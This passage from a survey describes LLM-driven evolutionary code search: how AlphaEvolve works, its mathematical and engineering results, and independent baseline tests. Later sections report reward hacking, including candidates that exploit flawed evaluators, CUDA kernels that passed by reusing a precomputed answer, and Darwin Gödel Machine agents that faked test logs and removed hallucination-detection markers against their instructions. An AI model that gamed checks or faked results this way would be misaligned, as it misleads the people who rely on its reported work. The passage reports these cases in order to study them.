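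AlphaDev (2023), by Daniel Mankowitz and others, did the same with processor instructions. Each move added an instruction, and the reward depended on whether the program was correct and fast. It found a routine for sorting three numbers with 17 instructions instead of 18, and a widely used C++ library adopted its sorting routines. Like STOKE, it worked on very short pieces of code.

Both systems learned from their own play, so they needed no examples of human work. But they started from scratch, and someone had to turn each kind of problem into a game and train a network to play it. A language model can start on any problem that someone can write as a program with a score.

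### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described FunSearch's much more capable successor, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. They compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programs sampled | millions | thousands |
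| Time to test one | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many accelerators |
| Language models | small | the strongest available |

AlphaEvolve runs many copies of this loop at once:

1. A person supplies a complete program, which can be very poor, and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. Comments in the program mark the blocks of code that may change.
2. The system draws a parent and several other programs from its archive and writes a prompt containing their code and scores. People can add advice, equations or research papers, and a language model can suggest further instructions, which evolve in an archive of their own.
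3. One of two Gemini models proposes edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent and gives its replacement. Gemini 2.0 Flash is quick and supplies many ideas, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
4. The system applies the edits and tests the child in stages, starting with small or easy tests. A child that does badly at one stage never reaches the next, more expensive one.
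5. The child goes into the archive with its scores and outputs.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains an image classifier. The parent program has three blocks of layers and an accuracy of 86.2%, and the prompt also includes an earlier program with 79.6%. The model generates an explanation that the network is too small and that a larger one will need something to prevent overfitting. Its first edit replaces the three blocks with six, and its second replaces the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which adds weight decay. The evaluator would train this child program briefly to catch crashes, then train and test it in full. If it scored well, it would appear in later prompts as a parent or an example.

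The weight decay is meant to counter a risk that the extra blocks create. Random mutation would make both edits at once only by luck.

The archive is "inspired by a combination" of MAP-Elites and islands, but Novikov and colleagues don't explain how it combines them. One simple way would be to give each island its own grid.

For most of the mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for answers, rather than the answers themselves. Asking a language model for an edit costs far more than testing one answer, such as an arrangement of points, so a conventional search can test vastly more arrangements for the same money. AlphaEvolve instead gives each search program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best arrangement found so far, so one call to the language model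 leads to a search through perhaps millions of arrangements. The programs that win early in a run tend to make large, rough improvements, and later ones make fine adjustments. Schmidhuber's 1987 idea of evolving the procedures that do the evolving was similar, and it is practical here because each lower-level search is short.

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to test which mattered, and every removal made the results worse. On matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem, they separately removed the archive, so that every prompt contained the same initial program, and the background information in the prompt. On matrix multiplication alone, they also tried using a single small model, keeping the instructions fixed, and evolving only one function instead of the whole file.

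They ran each version only three times and reported the results as curves of a combined score. In the version without the archive, the model also saw no earlier attempts. The comparison therefore shows that building on earlier programs helps, but not that doing so requires islands and a grid. Independent researchers later tested whether it does by comparing against simpler methods.

### Forty-eight multiplications

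AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. AlphaEvolve found it by evolving a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, starting from a standard version. Its changes over 15 mutations included adding random noise, switching to a different optimiser and adding a penalty that pulled the method's coefficients towards integers and half-integers. The evaluator rounded the coefficients before checking the method, so any method that passed was exact.

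According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes. It improved on the best known method for 14 and matched it for 38, so it fell short on the other two.

Critics soon pointed out that 48 was not new. cp4space (2022), a mathematics blog, had already mentioned a little-known method by Shmuel Winograd with the same number, and MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* gives one with 46. Winograd's trick uses the identity

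$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2$$

Each of the 16 entries of the answer is a sum of four products, which is two sums of this kind, so the brackets take 32 multiplications. The term x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so the computer can work out these terms once and reuse them. They take another 8 + 8 multiplications, making 48 in total.

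The identity holds only if y₂x₂ equals x₂y₂. That is true of numbers but generally false of matrices, so the trick, unlike Strassen's method, doesn't work on blocks. Novikov and colleagues note this in a footnote. Their claim was about methods that do work on blocks, and it still holds. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits AlphaEvolve with the first such method over the complex numbers.

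Because the new method can be applied to blocks, its savings compound. For matrices 1,024 entries wide, five rounds of it take 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. However, if the original matrices contain real numbers, the new method turns every multiplication into a complex one, which takes about three times as much computation. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) removed this drawback within weeks, and University of Lille researchers list that version in a public catalogue of such methods. Outsiders have thus both checked and improved the result. According to MaplePrimes, most software still uses the school method on small blocks, so the result has changed little in practice.

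Theorists also study how the number of operations grows as matrices become very large. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n^ω operations, where the exponent ω is 3 for the school method, 2.81 for Strassen's and 2.79 for the 48-multiplication method. Algorithms with far lower exponents are known, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* notes that they are faster only for absurdly large matrices.

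*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered the best known upper bound on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The proof relies on a numerical optimisation problem in which any permitted solution proves a bound. The paper separates the human and machine contributions more clearly than most published results. The researchers reformulated the problem so that a computer could adjust 7 million numbers instead of 25,000, and wrote a new optimiser for it, which together lowered the bound by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then refined the optimiser, which brought the total reduction to 0.000162, so it contributed about 40% of the improvement.

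Others are still working on the matrix multiplication exponent. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (October 2026) cites a paper that reports an improvement and credits "a MacBook and a proof assistant" in its title.

### Sixty-seven problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It equalled the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. One of the problems it improved on was the kissing number, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the record had been 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. As with the cap set, a computer can check the arrangement pair by pair.

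Success rates like these depend on the choice of problems. Georgiev, the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues later published results for 67 problems, including the failures and the ones they tried only briefly. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short of it in some. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. The researchers suspect that experts using ordinary methods could also have found some of the improvements, but not for so many problems at once.

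It did best when the score rose smoothly as candidates got closer to the answer. In one problem about cylinders that must all touch each other, measuring the distances between them, which gives partial credit for a near miss, worked better than counting the pairs that touched.

AlphaEvolve also produced candidates that scored well because of flaws in its evaluators. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can check this only at a limited number of points, and some candidates broke the requirement between those points. In other problems the evaluator relied on a cheap language model, and candidates benefited from its mistakes.

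Expert advice made a large difference to AlphaEvolve's results. One task was to find the smallest set with a certain property in a grid of q by q points, where q is the square of a prime. On its own, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, but not how, and it did. Researchers can't give this kind of hint for an open problem, because they don't yet know what is possible.

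On a simple problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small model many times, for a few dollars in total. The small model needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much. On a harder problem, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions.

In one case, AI systems handled every step after the researchers posed the problem. AlphaEvolve found a construction that seemed to work for a whole family of grids, another Google system called Deep Think wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into a form a computer could verify. More often, the proofs were too difficult to translate this way, and people checked them by hand.

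Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that can be reached by combining known ideas but that nobody had yet spent the time to find. They don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Savings inside Google

Google's own computers gave AlphaEvolve problems with more obvious economic value. One was deciding which machine in a data centre should run each incoming job. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs, even if most of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve started from the rule in use and found a new one, which sends the job to the machine with the highest value of

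$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

where c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take and m is the share of its free memory.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. For a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. For a machine with 20 processors and 10 gigabytes free, c is 0.1, m is 0.8 and the score is about −9. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher. The second machine would have been left with 18 free processors but only 2 gigabytes of free memory.

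The formula only ranks machines that can run the job, so it can't cause an invalid assignment. Novikov and colleagues tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it across Google. They report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle.

A second problem was how to cut large matrices into tiles that fit in a chip's fast memory. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the tile size, using half of a collection of real cases for the search and the other half for testing. The new rule made an important piece of Gemini's training code (a kernel) 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Gemini thus helped speed up its own training. The two figures imply that this kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time.

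AlphaEvolve also made the attention code of one Transformer 32% faster, and engineers confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input. It found unnecessary bits to remove from a circuit for Google's TPU chips. Novikov and colleagues add that the software used at a later stage of chip design had independently found the same improvement.

Nobody outside Google can measure any of this. The company has good reason not to install code that slows its data centres, but it also sells AlphaEvolve. Its accounts sometimes differ. Novikov and colleagues say the search replaced several months of engineering work on the kernel, while the public announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts that work at weeks.

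Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, praises a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that went into the next generation of these chips, but the report doesn't give its size or speed. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to delete when a cache, a small fast memory, is full. Such work had previously taken people months. The clearest figure is for Spanner, a Google database that writes more data to its disks than users ask it to store, because it keeps reorganising its files. AlphaEvolve reduced the ratio of data written to data stored by 20%, so if storing one gigabyte used to mean writing ten, it now means writing eight.

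Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, give a much fuller account of one project. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but very slowly. They ran AlphaEvolve on 100 TPU chips for 24 hours and reduced the time for a basic operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. Three changes did most of the work:

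| Change | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|
| Handle eight steps of a loop together, so that they share data | 10 ms | 7.8 ms |
| Split a large table in two, so that loading overlaps with computing | 7.8 ms | 6.3 ms |
| Remove a needless conversion between number formats | 6.3 ms | 3.5 ms |

Their evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate, decrypted the result and compared it with the right answer. It scored only candidates that passed. A programmer also reviewed the winning code before it went into the library, because random tests can't prove that two programs always agree. A skilled engineer might have tried any of these changes, and the paper identifies the code for each one so that other people can examine it.

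### Outside customers

Google gave some customers early access to AlphaEvolve in December 2025 and opened it to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). A customer must supply a starting program and an evaluator (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). The evaluator runs on the customer's own computers and sends back only the scores.

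Their announcement quotes many satisfied AlphaEvolve customers. Klarna, a payments company, tested nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. FM Logistic shortened its warehouse staff's walking routes by 10.4%, and Coolblue, a retailer, improved its sales forecasts by over 5% in 200 iterations. At the advertising company WPP, manual tuning by staff had improved predictions by only about 1%, while AlphaEvolve's changes improved them by 5–10%. The announcement mentions no failures, and no customer reports how a simpler search would have done on the same programs.

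At least one of the claims is doubtful. Researchers at Old Dominion University used AlphaEvolve to look for formulas that describe how death rates rise with age. They report that it rediscovered a model from the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature". But Gemini's training data very probably included papers about that model, so the formula may have come from there. The same doubt applies to any rediscovery by a language model, but not to AutoML-Zero's rediscovery of backpropagation, because AutoML-Zero was not trained on any text.

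## What the evolutionary part contributes: tests from 2025 and 2026

AlphaEvolve's good results could come from the evolutionary loop, the language model that writes the edits, or the people who set up the problem and its evaluator. One way to measure the loop's contribution is to remove it, keep the same model and problem, and see how much worse the results get. In 2019, researchers tested architecture searches in a similar way by comparing them with random search. Google hasn't published AlphaEvolve's code, so outside groups have mostly run such tests on open-source systems that resemble it.

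### Sampling without selection

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), Gideoni, Risi and Gal tested ShinkaEvolve, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2025. ShinkaEvolve keeps its programs in several separate populations, called islands, rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones, and sends more of its requests to whichever language model has been doing best. The test came partly from within Sakana AI, where Risi works and Gideoni did part of the research as an intern.

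They compared it with two baselines. The first, repeated sampling, gives the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. The second samples in rounds of 20. From the second round on, each prompt also contains three programs from the previous round, with their scores. These are drawn at random from the programs that ran without crashing. After ten rounds it starts again from scratch. Neither baseline selects by score until the end.

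All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, the same plain prompts and $20 of model calls on each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine, with two wins, two ties and five losses. Sampling in rounds did so on six, with four wins, two ties and three losses. Four of the problems show the range of results:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve (as reported) | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sampling in rounds |
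|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 26 circles in a square, largest total radius | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Place 11 points in a triangle, largest smallest triangle between them | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions, higher is better | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Uncertainty inequality, lower is better | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

In the 100-bit example, inheritance and selection together made the search about 10²⁷ times faster. In these tests, selection seems to help very little, probably because a language model's first attempt is already a sensible program, and often one that runs its own search.

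Both baselines also did well on programming contests, beating ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems with 50 programs per problem. Sampling in rounds beat AIDE, a system built for machine learning competitions, on six of ten such competitions, but repeated sampling beat it on only two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran at the first attempt, so both baselines also needed a step in which the model read the error messages and fixed the code. Building on earlier attempts clearly helps on some tasks, even if choosing those attempts by score adds little.

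A serious weakness of the mathematical comparison is that ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so one lucky or unlucky run could reverse several of the nine results. The budget was also small, with the three methods together costing over $70 a problem. On the kissing number, none of them came near 592, the record before AlphaEvolve, so the test can't show which would reach it with more money. Gideoni and colleagues think their conclusion holds at larger budgets. They cite work by George Tsoukalas and others, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple system competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems.

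### What people put into the problem

The last row of the table shows a four-way tie. The problem concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Neither may be positive at zero, and both must stay at or above zero beyond some distance from zero. If A(f) is the smallest such distance for f, the product A(f)·A(f̂) can't be smaller than a certain constant, whose value nobody knows. Any function that meets these conditions gives an upper bound on the constant.

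AlphaEvolve and the other methods all used a form of function that mathematicians had proposed in 2017:

$$f(x) = \left[\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 H_4(y) + \alpha_2 H_8(y) + \alpha_3 H_{12}(y)\right]e^{-\pi x^2}, \qquad y = \sqrt{2\pi}\,x$$

The H's are Hermite polynomials, and the search chooses the α's so that f(0) = 0. A function of this form is its own Fourier transform, so the bound is A(f)².

With only the first two terms, the condition f(0) = 0 fixes f up to a constant factor, so there is nothing to search for. Since H₄(y) = 16y⁴ − 48y² + 12, the condition requires α₀ = −12α₁, and f is proportional to y²(y² − 3)e^(−πx²). This is negative until y² = 3, or x² = 3/(2π), which gives a bound of 0.477. Adding the next two terms can move the last sign change closer to zero and so lower the bound. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 this way, and all four systems lowered it to 0.3521.

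Gideoni and colleagues then allowed four more terms, up to H₂₈, and rescaled the polynomials, whose huge coefficients had been causing numerical errors. On the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound by about 0.0039, nearly 20 times as much as searching within the old one had. A computer still had to find the coefficients, but the choice of method made no difference. They also made the formulation of the packing problem worse, by limiting the circles to a radius of 0.1, and all three methods stopped at a total of 2.514.

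People also contribute through the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for the 26 circles gives the best known total and suggests, among other things, putting larger circles in the middle and using a particular optimisation package. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in three runs out of three with this prompt, and in one out of three with a plain prompt. That is weak evidence by itself, since if the prompt made no difference, four successes in six runs would be split this way one time in five. But the prompt also affected both baselines, which did worse with it than without it, probably because ShinkaEvolve's developers had written it to prevent their own system's mistakes. When each system in a published comparison uses its own prompt, some of the difference in results may come from the prompts.

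*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind researchers spent nine months building an interface for AlphaEvolve with experts inside the company. The experts usually knew what they wanted to maximise but needed many months to find objectives that AlphaEvolve could make progress on. For kissing numbers, for example, they learned to ask for a program that searches for arrangements of spheres instead of asking for an arrangement directly.

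Eleven university mathematicians then used the interface for three months and ran over 2,300 experiments. One of them wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. The score was the number of cuts, which hardly ever changed, so the search had no direction, as with the blocks of ten bits. A member of the team suggested allowing the search to miss some edges for a high penalty. The mathematician had already warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them, so partial credit might lead the search the wrong way.

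Several participants published papers on what they found, so the effort was worthwhile. The study had no comparison group, though, and the people who ran it had also built the interface. It shows that experts put a great deal of effort into the objective, but not how much that effort contributed to the results.

### What the edits change

The final score of a run gives little idea of how the run got there. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, therefore recorded every program in 121 runs of 100 steps each. The runs covered four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, and 16 tasks, six in mathematics and ten from programming contests. A language model then sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine kinds, with many edits belonging to two or more:

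| Kind of edit | What changes |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Numbers such as a step size, with the algorithm left alone |
| Local refinement | Part of an existing routine |
| Architectural change | The approach in a core part of the algorithm |
| Composition | A new part works alongside the old ones |
| Efficiency | The same output takes less computation |
| Bug fix | A mistake disappears |
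| Pruning | A part of the program disappears |
| Refactor | The arrangement of the code, but not its behaviour |
| External dependency | The program starts or stops using an outside library |

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common kind of edit, but other kinds were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.6 times as high for edits that changed an external library, and about 1.6 times as high for efficiency edits and architectural changes. The 3.6 figure is shaky because it is based on 104 edits, and this was the only label on which the language model and a human checker did not agree well. Tuning was, however, more common among the edits that set a new best score than among edits in general.

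In a typical run, about 30% of added lines were ones that earlier edits had deleted, counting near-copies that differed only in a number or a comment. One run changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored 0.99992 a few steps later, then removed and restored it again. The share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some growth is natural because deleted lines accumulate, but the searches were also retesting code they had already tried.

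The lines of descent were also short, with a median of six generations from the starting program to the best one in mathematics and four in the programming contests. Most of the 100 steps went into branches that did not lead to the best program.

To find out how much of the progress was only tuning, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and froze everything except some constants, usually about six. They then adjusted these constants with Bayesian optimisation in 24 trials, which improved 22 of 36 programs. For 15 programs, they compared the tuned score with the best score from the whole evolutionary run, and tuning matched or beat it on 13. In the most extreme case, tuning brought a program to 0.886, while the run it came from had ended at 0.521.

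So on these mathematical problems, an ordinary optimiser could have replaced most of the later steps of evolution, and it needs only one call to a language model. But the optimiser tuned programs that the evolutionary runs had produced, so the test is not evidence that the earlier steps could be replaced too.

### The case for evolution

The best evidence that evolution helps comes from CodeEvolve, an open-source system from the Brazilian company Inter and the Federal University of Minas Gerais. It combines islands, a MAP-Elites archive, prompts that show several earlier programs, and a second population of evolving prompts. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, another open-source system. All three used the same small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with equal budgets and three runs each. CodeEvolve found the best answer on six of nine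 problems.

The CodeEvolve paper also tested a version without evolution, which gave the model the same starting program and prompt every time. This is close to repeated sampling, and on average it did worse than the full system on every problem. A basic evolutionary loop without CodeEvolve's special features also did worse. On the 26-circle problem, this basic loop needed more than twice as many trials to match the full system.

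This seems to contradict the baseline study, but the two used very different models. ShinkaEvolve's best total for 26 circles in three runs with the small model was 2.61551, while its one run with Gemini reached 2.63598. A weaker model's independent attempts are good less often, so it has more to gain from building on its earlier successes. Evolution may therefore be partly a way to save money. CodeEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's reported total for 26 circles after about $6 of calls to the small model, compared with about $35 of calls to Gemini.

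Other explanations are possible. Assumpção and colleagues knew their own system best, whereas Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve was not competitive on its default settings and had to adjust it. A win on the circle problems also means little, because AlphaEvolve's 2.63586 and the others' 2.63598 differ by less than one part in 20,000.

AlphaEvolve itself runs at a larger scale than the independent tests. Bäuerle and colleagues say that a run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them over a thousand lines long. Its 48-multiplication method took 15 mutations, far more than the typical line of descent in the 121 recorded runs. Evolution may matter more when improvements have to build on one another over that many steps, but none of the independent tests was large enough to show whether it does.

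Training the language model during the search can also improve results. In the systems described so far, the model learns nothing permanent, since earlier successes reach it only through the prompt. EvoTune, which Anja Surina and others presented in 2025, alternates between evolving programs and training the model to prefer higher-scoring programs to lower-scoring ones. On problems such as packing items into bins, it found better programs than the same search with an unchanged model. ThetaEvolve, a later system that also trains its model, reportedly matched ShinkaEvolve's packing of 26 circles using a model with only 8 billion weights. Both results favour learning from scores, but much of that learning now happens through gradient descent on the model's weights.

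### Hypotheses in place of evolution

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built a system that had to work more as scientists say they do, rather than by trying thousands of variations and keeping the best. Before each change, the model wrote down a hypothesis and predicted a range for the score. It then wrote the code, tested it and had to explain any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stopped, a second agent proposed a new way of looking at the problem.

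The task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The system wrote an algorithm that distinguished real binding regions from decoys better than STREME, a standard tool. Its average score was 0.842, against 0.803 for STREME, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A version translated into C ran 11 times as fast.

Smith then tested whether the scientific method had been responsible, with a plan registered in advance. Each version of the system had ten runs of 15 steps, and the comparison was the best of 15 independent attempts by the same model:

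| Method | Average score after 15 steps or attempts |
|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.794 |
| Best of 15 independent attempts | about 0.846 |
| Only the problem, the evaluator, a baseline and the last attempt | 0.890 |

The full method scored lowest and used seven to eight times as many tokens (fragments of text) as the independent attempts. In the versions that predicted scores, the true score fell within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, and most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic.

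Smith goes a little too far in concluding that designs like AlphaEvolve's, with populations and outside selection, were right. The simplest version, which improved on its last attempt, is closer to a hill climber than to a population. Even its lead disappeared on real DNA data that the search hadn't used, where the best programs from the three methods scored 0.877, 0.876 and 0.874. The test also covered only one task, one small set of runs and one model, GLM-4.7, and a stronger model might make better use of its hypotheses.

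### High scores that did not last

Searches with language models still produce scores that overstate what a candidate can do, sometimes because of noise. For part of their study, Gideoni and colleagues searched for agent scaffolds (the code that decides how to call a language model and combine its answers) that would solve questions from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Researchers usually test each scaffold three times on the contest's 30 questions. Gideoni and colleagues estimated that reducing the random error to half a percentage point would take over 60 tests of each question. With three tests, the error is therefore at least 2.2 points. If a search tries 50 equally good scaffolds, the luckiest will look about 5 points better than it is.

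The scaffolds that the searches chose using the 2024 contest scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 contest. A hand-written scaffold that asked the model five or ten times and took the most common answer dropped only about 5 points and beat all of them. Gideoni and colleagues then retested the top fifth of the scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing one. With this change, plain repeated sampling found a scaffold about as good as the hand-written one that asked ten times.

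In other cases, the program has adapted to the visible tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs from 30 of their programming contest runs on the contest's hidden tests. In nine of the runs, the final program scored higher than the starting program on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

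Language models can also exploit an evaluator in ways that random edits would rarely find. A mathematician who used AlphaEvolve reported that it fooled the scoring program by defining a new kind of list with a different meaning of "length". Google's interface now has a second model check for known loopholes before a run starts, but new ones have still appeared.

The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It used a language model and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on an Nvidia graphics processor. Sakana claimed that its kernels were often 10 to 100 times faster than the ordinary versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Within about a day, outside programmers had rerun some of the kernels and found that one with a claimed speedup of 150 times was three times slower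 than the original.

The evaluator computed the correct answer first, then checked each kernel's output against it. The memory assigned to a kernel's output could apparently still contain that answer, so a kernel could leave it unchanged, skip most of the work and pass. Because the search kept the fastest kernels that passed, it favoured those that did the least work. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a way to cheat, apologised, and said it would tighten the evaluator and revise its paper.

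## 2024–2026: search applied to AI agents and model designs

Sakana AI's kernels were meant to make existing AI systems run faster, but other groups have used the same kind of search to look for better AI systems. The agent scaffold takes the least compute to search over, because it is ordinary code and a new version can be tested without any training.

### Agents that design agents

Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune described such a search in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024). Each candidate is a single function that takes a task and returns an answer, using ready-made code for calling a language model. The search works as follows:

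1. Put some known, hand-written scaffolds and their scores in an archive.
2. Show the archive to a language model, the meta agent, which describes a new idea in words and then writes the code for it.
3. Have the meta agent review its design twice to check that it is new.
4. Test the scaffold on validation questions. If it crashes, the meta agent tries to repair it, up to five times.
5. Add the scaffold to the archive and return to step 2.

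In the main experiments, a version of GPT-4 wrote the scaffolds and the weaker GPT-3.5 ran inside them. The best scaffolds beat hand-written ones by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 points on a mathematics test. GPT-3.5 was already outdated in 2024. Later models need no prompting to do much of what a scaffold had to make GPT-3.5 do, such as checking its own work, so the gains may not carry over to them.

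The archive keeps every design, and the meta agent receives all of them. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) found that showing the meta agent every earlier design gave worse results than showing it none. Selecting which designs to show, as an evolutionary algorithm does, worked better. On most of the data sets, the improvement didn't justify the cost of the search.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

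The meta agent in that search never changes, even as its designs improve. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed this limit by having each agent edit its own code. Instead of requiring proofs, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine did, they test each new agent on programming tasks, assuming that an agent that programs better is also better at reprogramming itself.

1. The archive starts with one simple coding agent. It has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files.
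2. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working children, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own tests and proposes one new feature.
4. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
5. The system tries the child on 10 tasks and discards it if it can no longer edit code.
6. The other children get 50 more tasks, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest get another 140. They all go into the archive, including those that did worse than their parents.

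Each run produced 80 children. The two benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

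The last two rows show how much a search can overstate the performance of the design it selects. Nearly a third of the gain on the 50 tasks disappeared on the full set.

The agents' changes let them view part of a file and replace a piece of text instead of the whole file. The agents also began to make several attempts at a task and use another model call to choose the best one. The extra attempts and model call make each task more expensive, which the percentages don't reflect.

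The first agent was deliberately basic, so the result looks more modest against a stronger baseline. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 49% on SWE-bench Verified for the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a simple scaffold that also had a command tool and a tool for replacing text. The comparison is rough because Anthropic used all 500 tasks, but the search seems to have reached about the same performance that Anthropic already had.

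Zhang and colleagues tested two reduced versions of their system. In one, the first agent wrote all the changes, so the process of changing agents never improved as the agents did. This version made early progress and then levelled off. The other kept only the latest working agent, so one bad change could hold back everything after it. The full system beat both on both benchmarks. Its best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, which strict hill climbing would have discarded.

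The language model's weights stayed fixed. The search worked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the strongest models when it came out, though Anthropic doesn't publish its size. The improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With the smaller o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. Nobody has shown that the same scaffold would help the much stronger models of 2026.

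One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and, by the researchers' estimate, cost around $22,000. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were fixed, so the agents could change themselves but not the search.

### Faked test results

The researchers also reported that some agents wrote fake logs from a testing tool they had not run, showing that their code had passed. The fake logs then became part of the model's input, and the agents carried on as if the code worked.

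Zhang and colleagues tried using the search to reduce this behaviour by scoring agents with a detector that relied on markers in the tool-use logs. One agent removed the markers, against its instructions, and scored well because the detector then had nothing to find. Like H59 in Eurisko, it raised its score by altering the record the score was based on. The researchers could trace the change because the archive holds every agent's code and ancestry.

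### Successors

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two later systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, because a high-scoring agent may still produce poor offspring. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while it works on a task, instead of running a long search beforehand.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two more, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, in which the program can also edit the procedure that makes the changes. This is close to Schmidhuber's 1987 proposal, and more practical now that language models can write working code. None of these systems retrains the underlying model.

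### ASI-Arch and cheaper attention

Better scaffolds improve a model's results, but designing a better model requires training each candidate. In July 2025 a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University announced ASI-Arch in the paper *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*.

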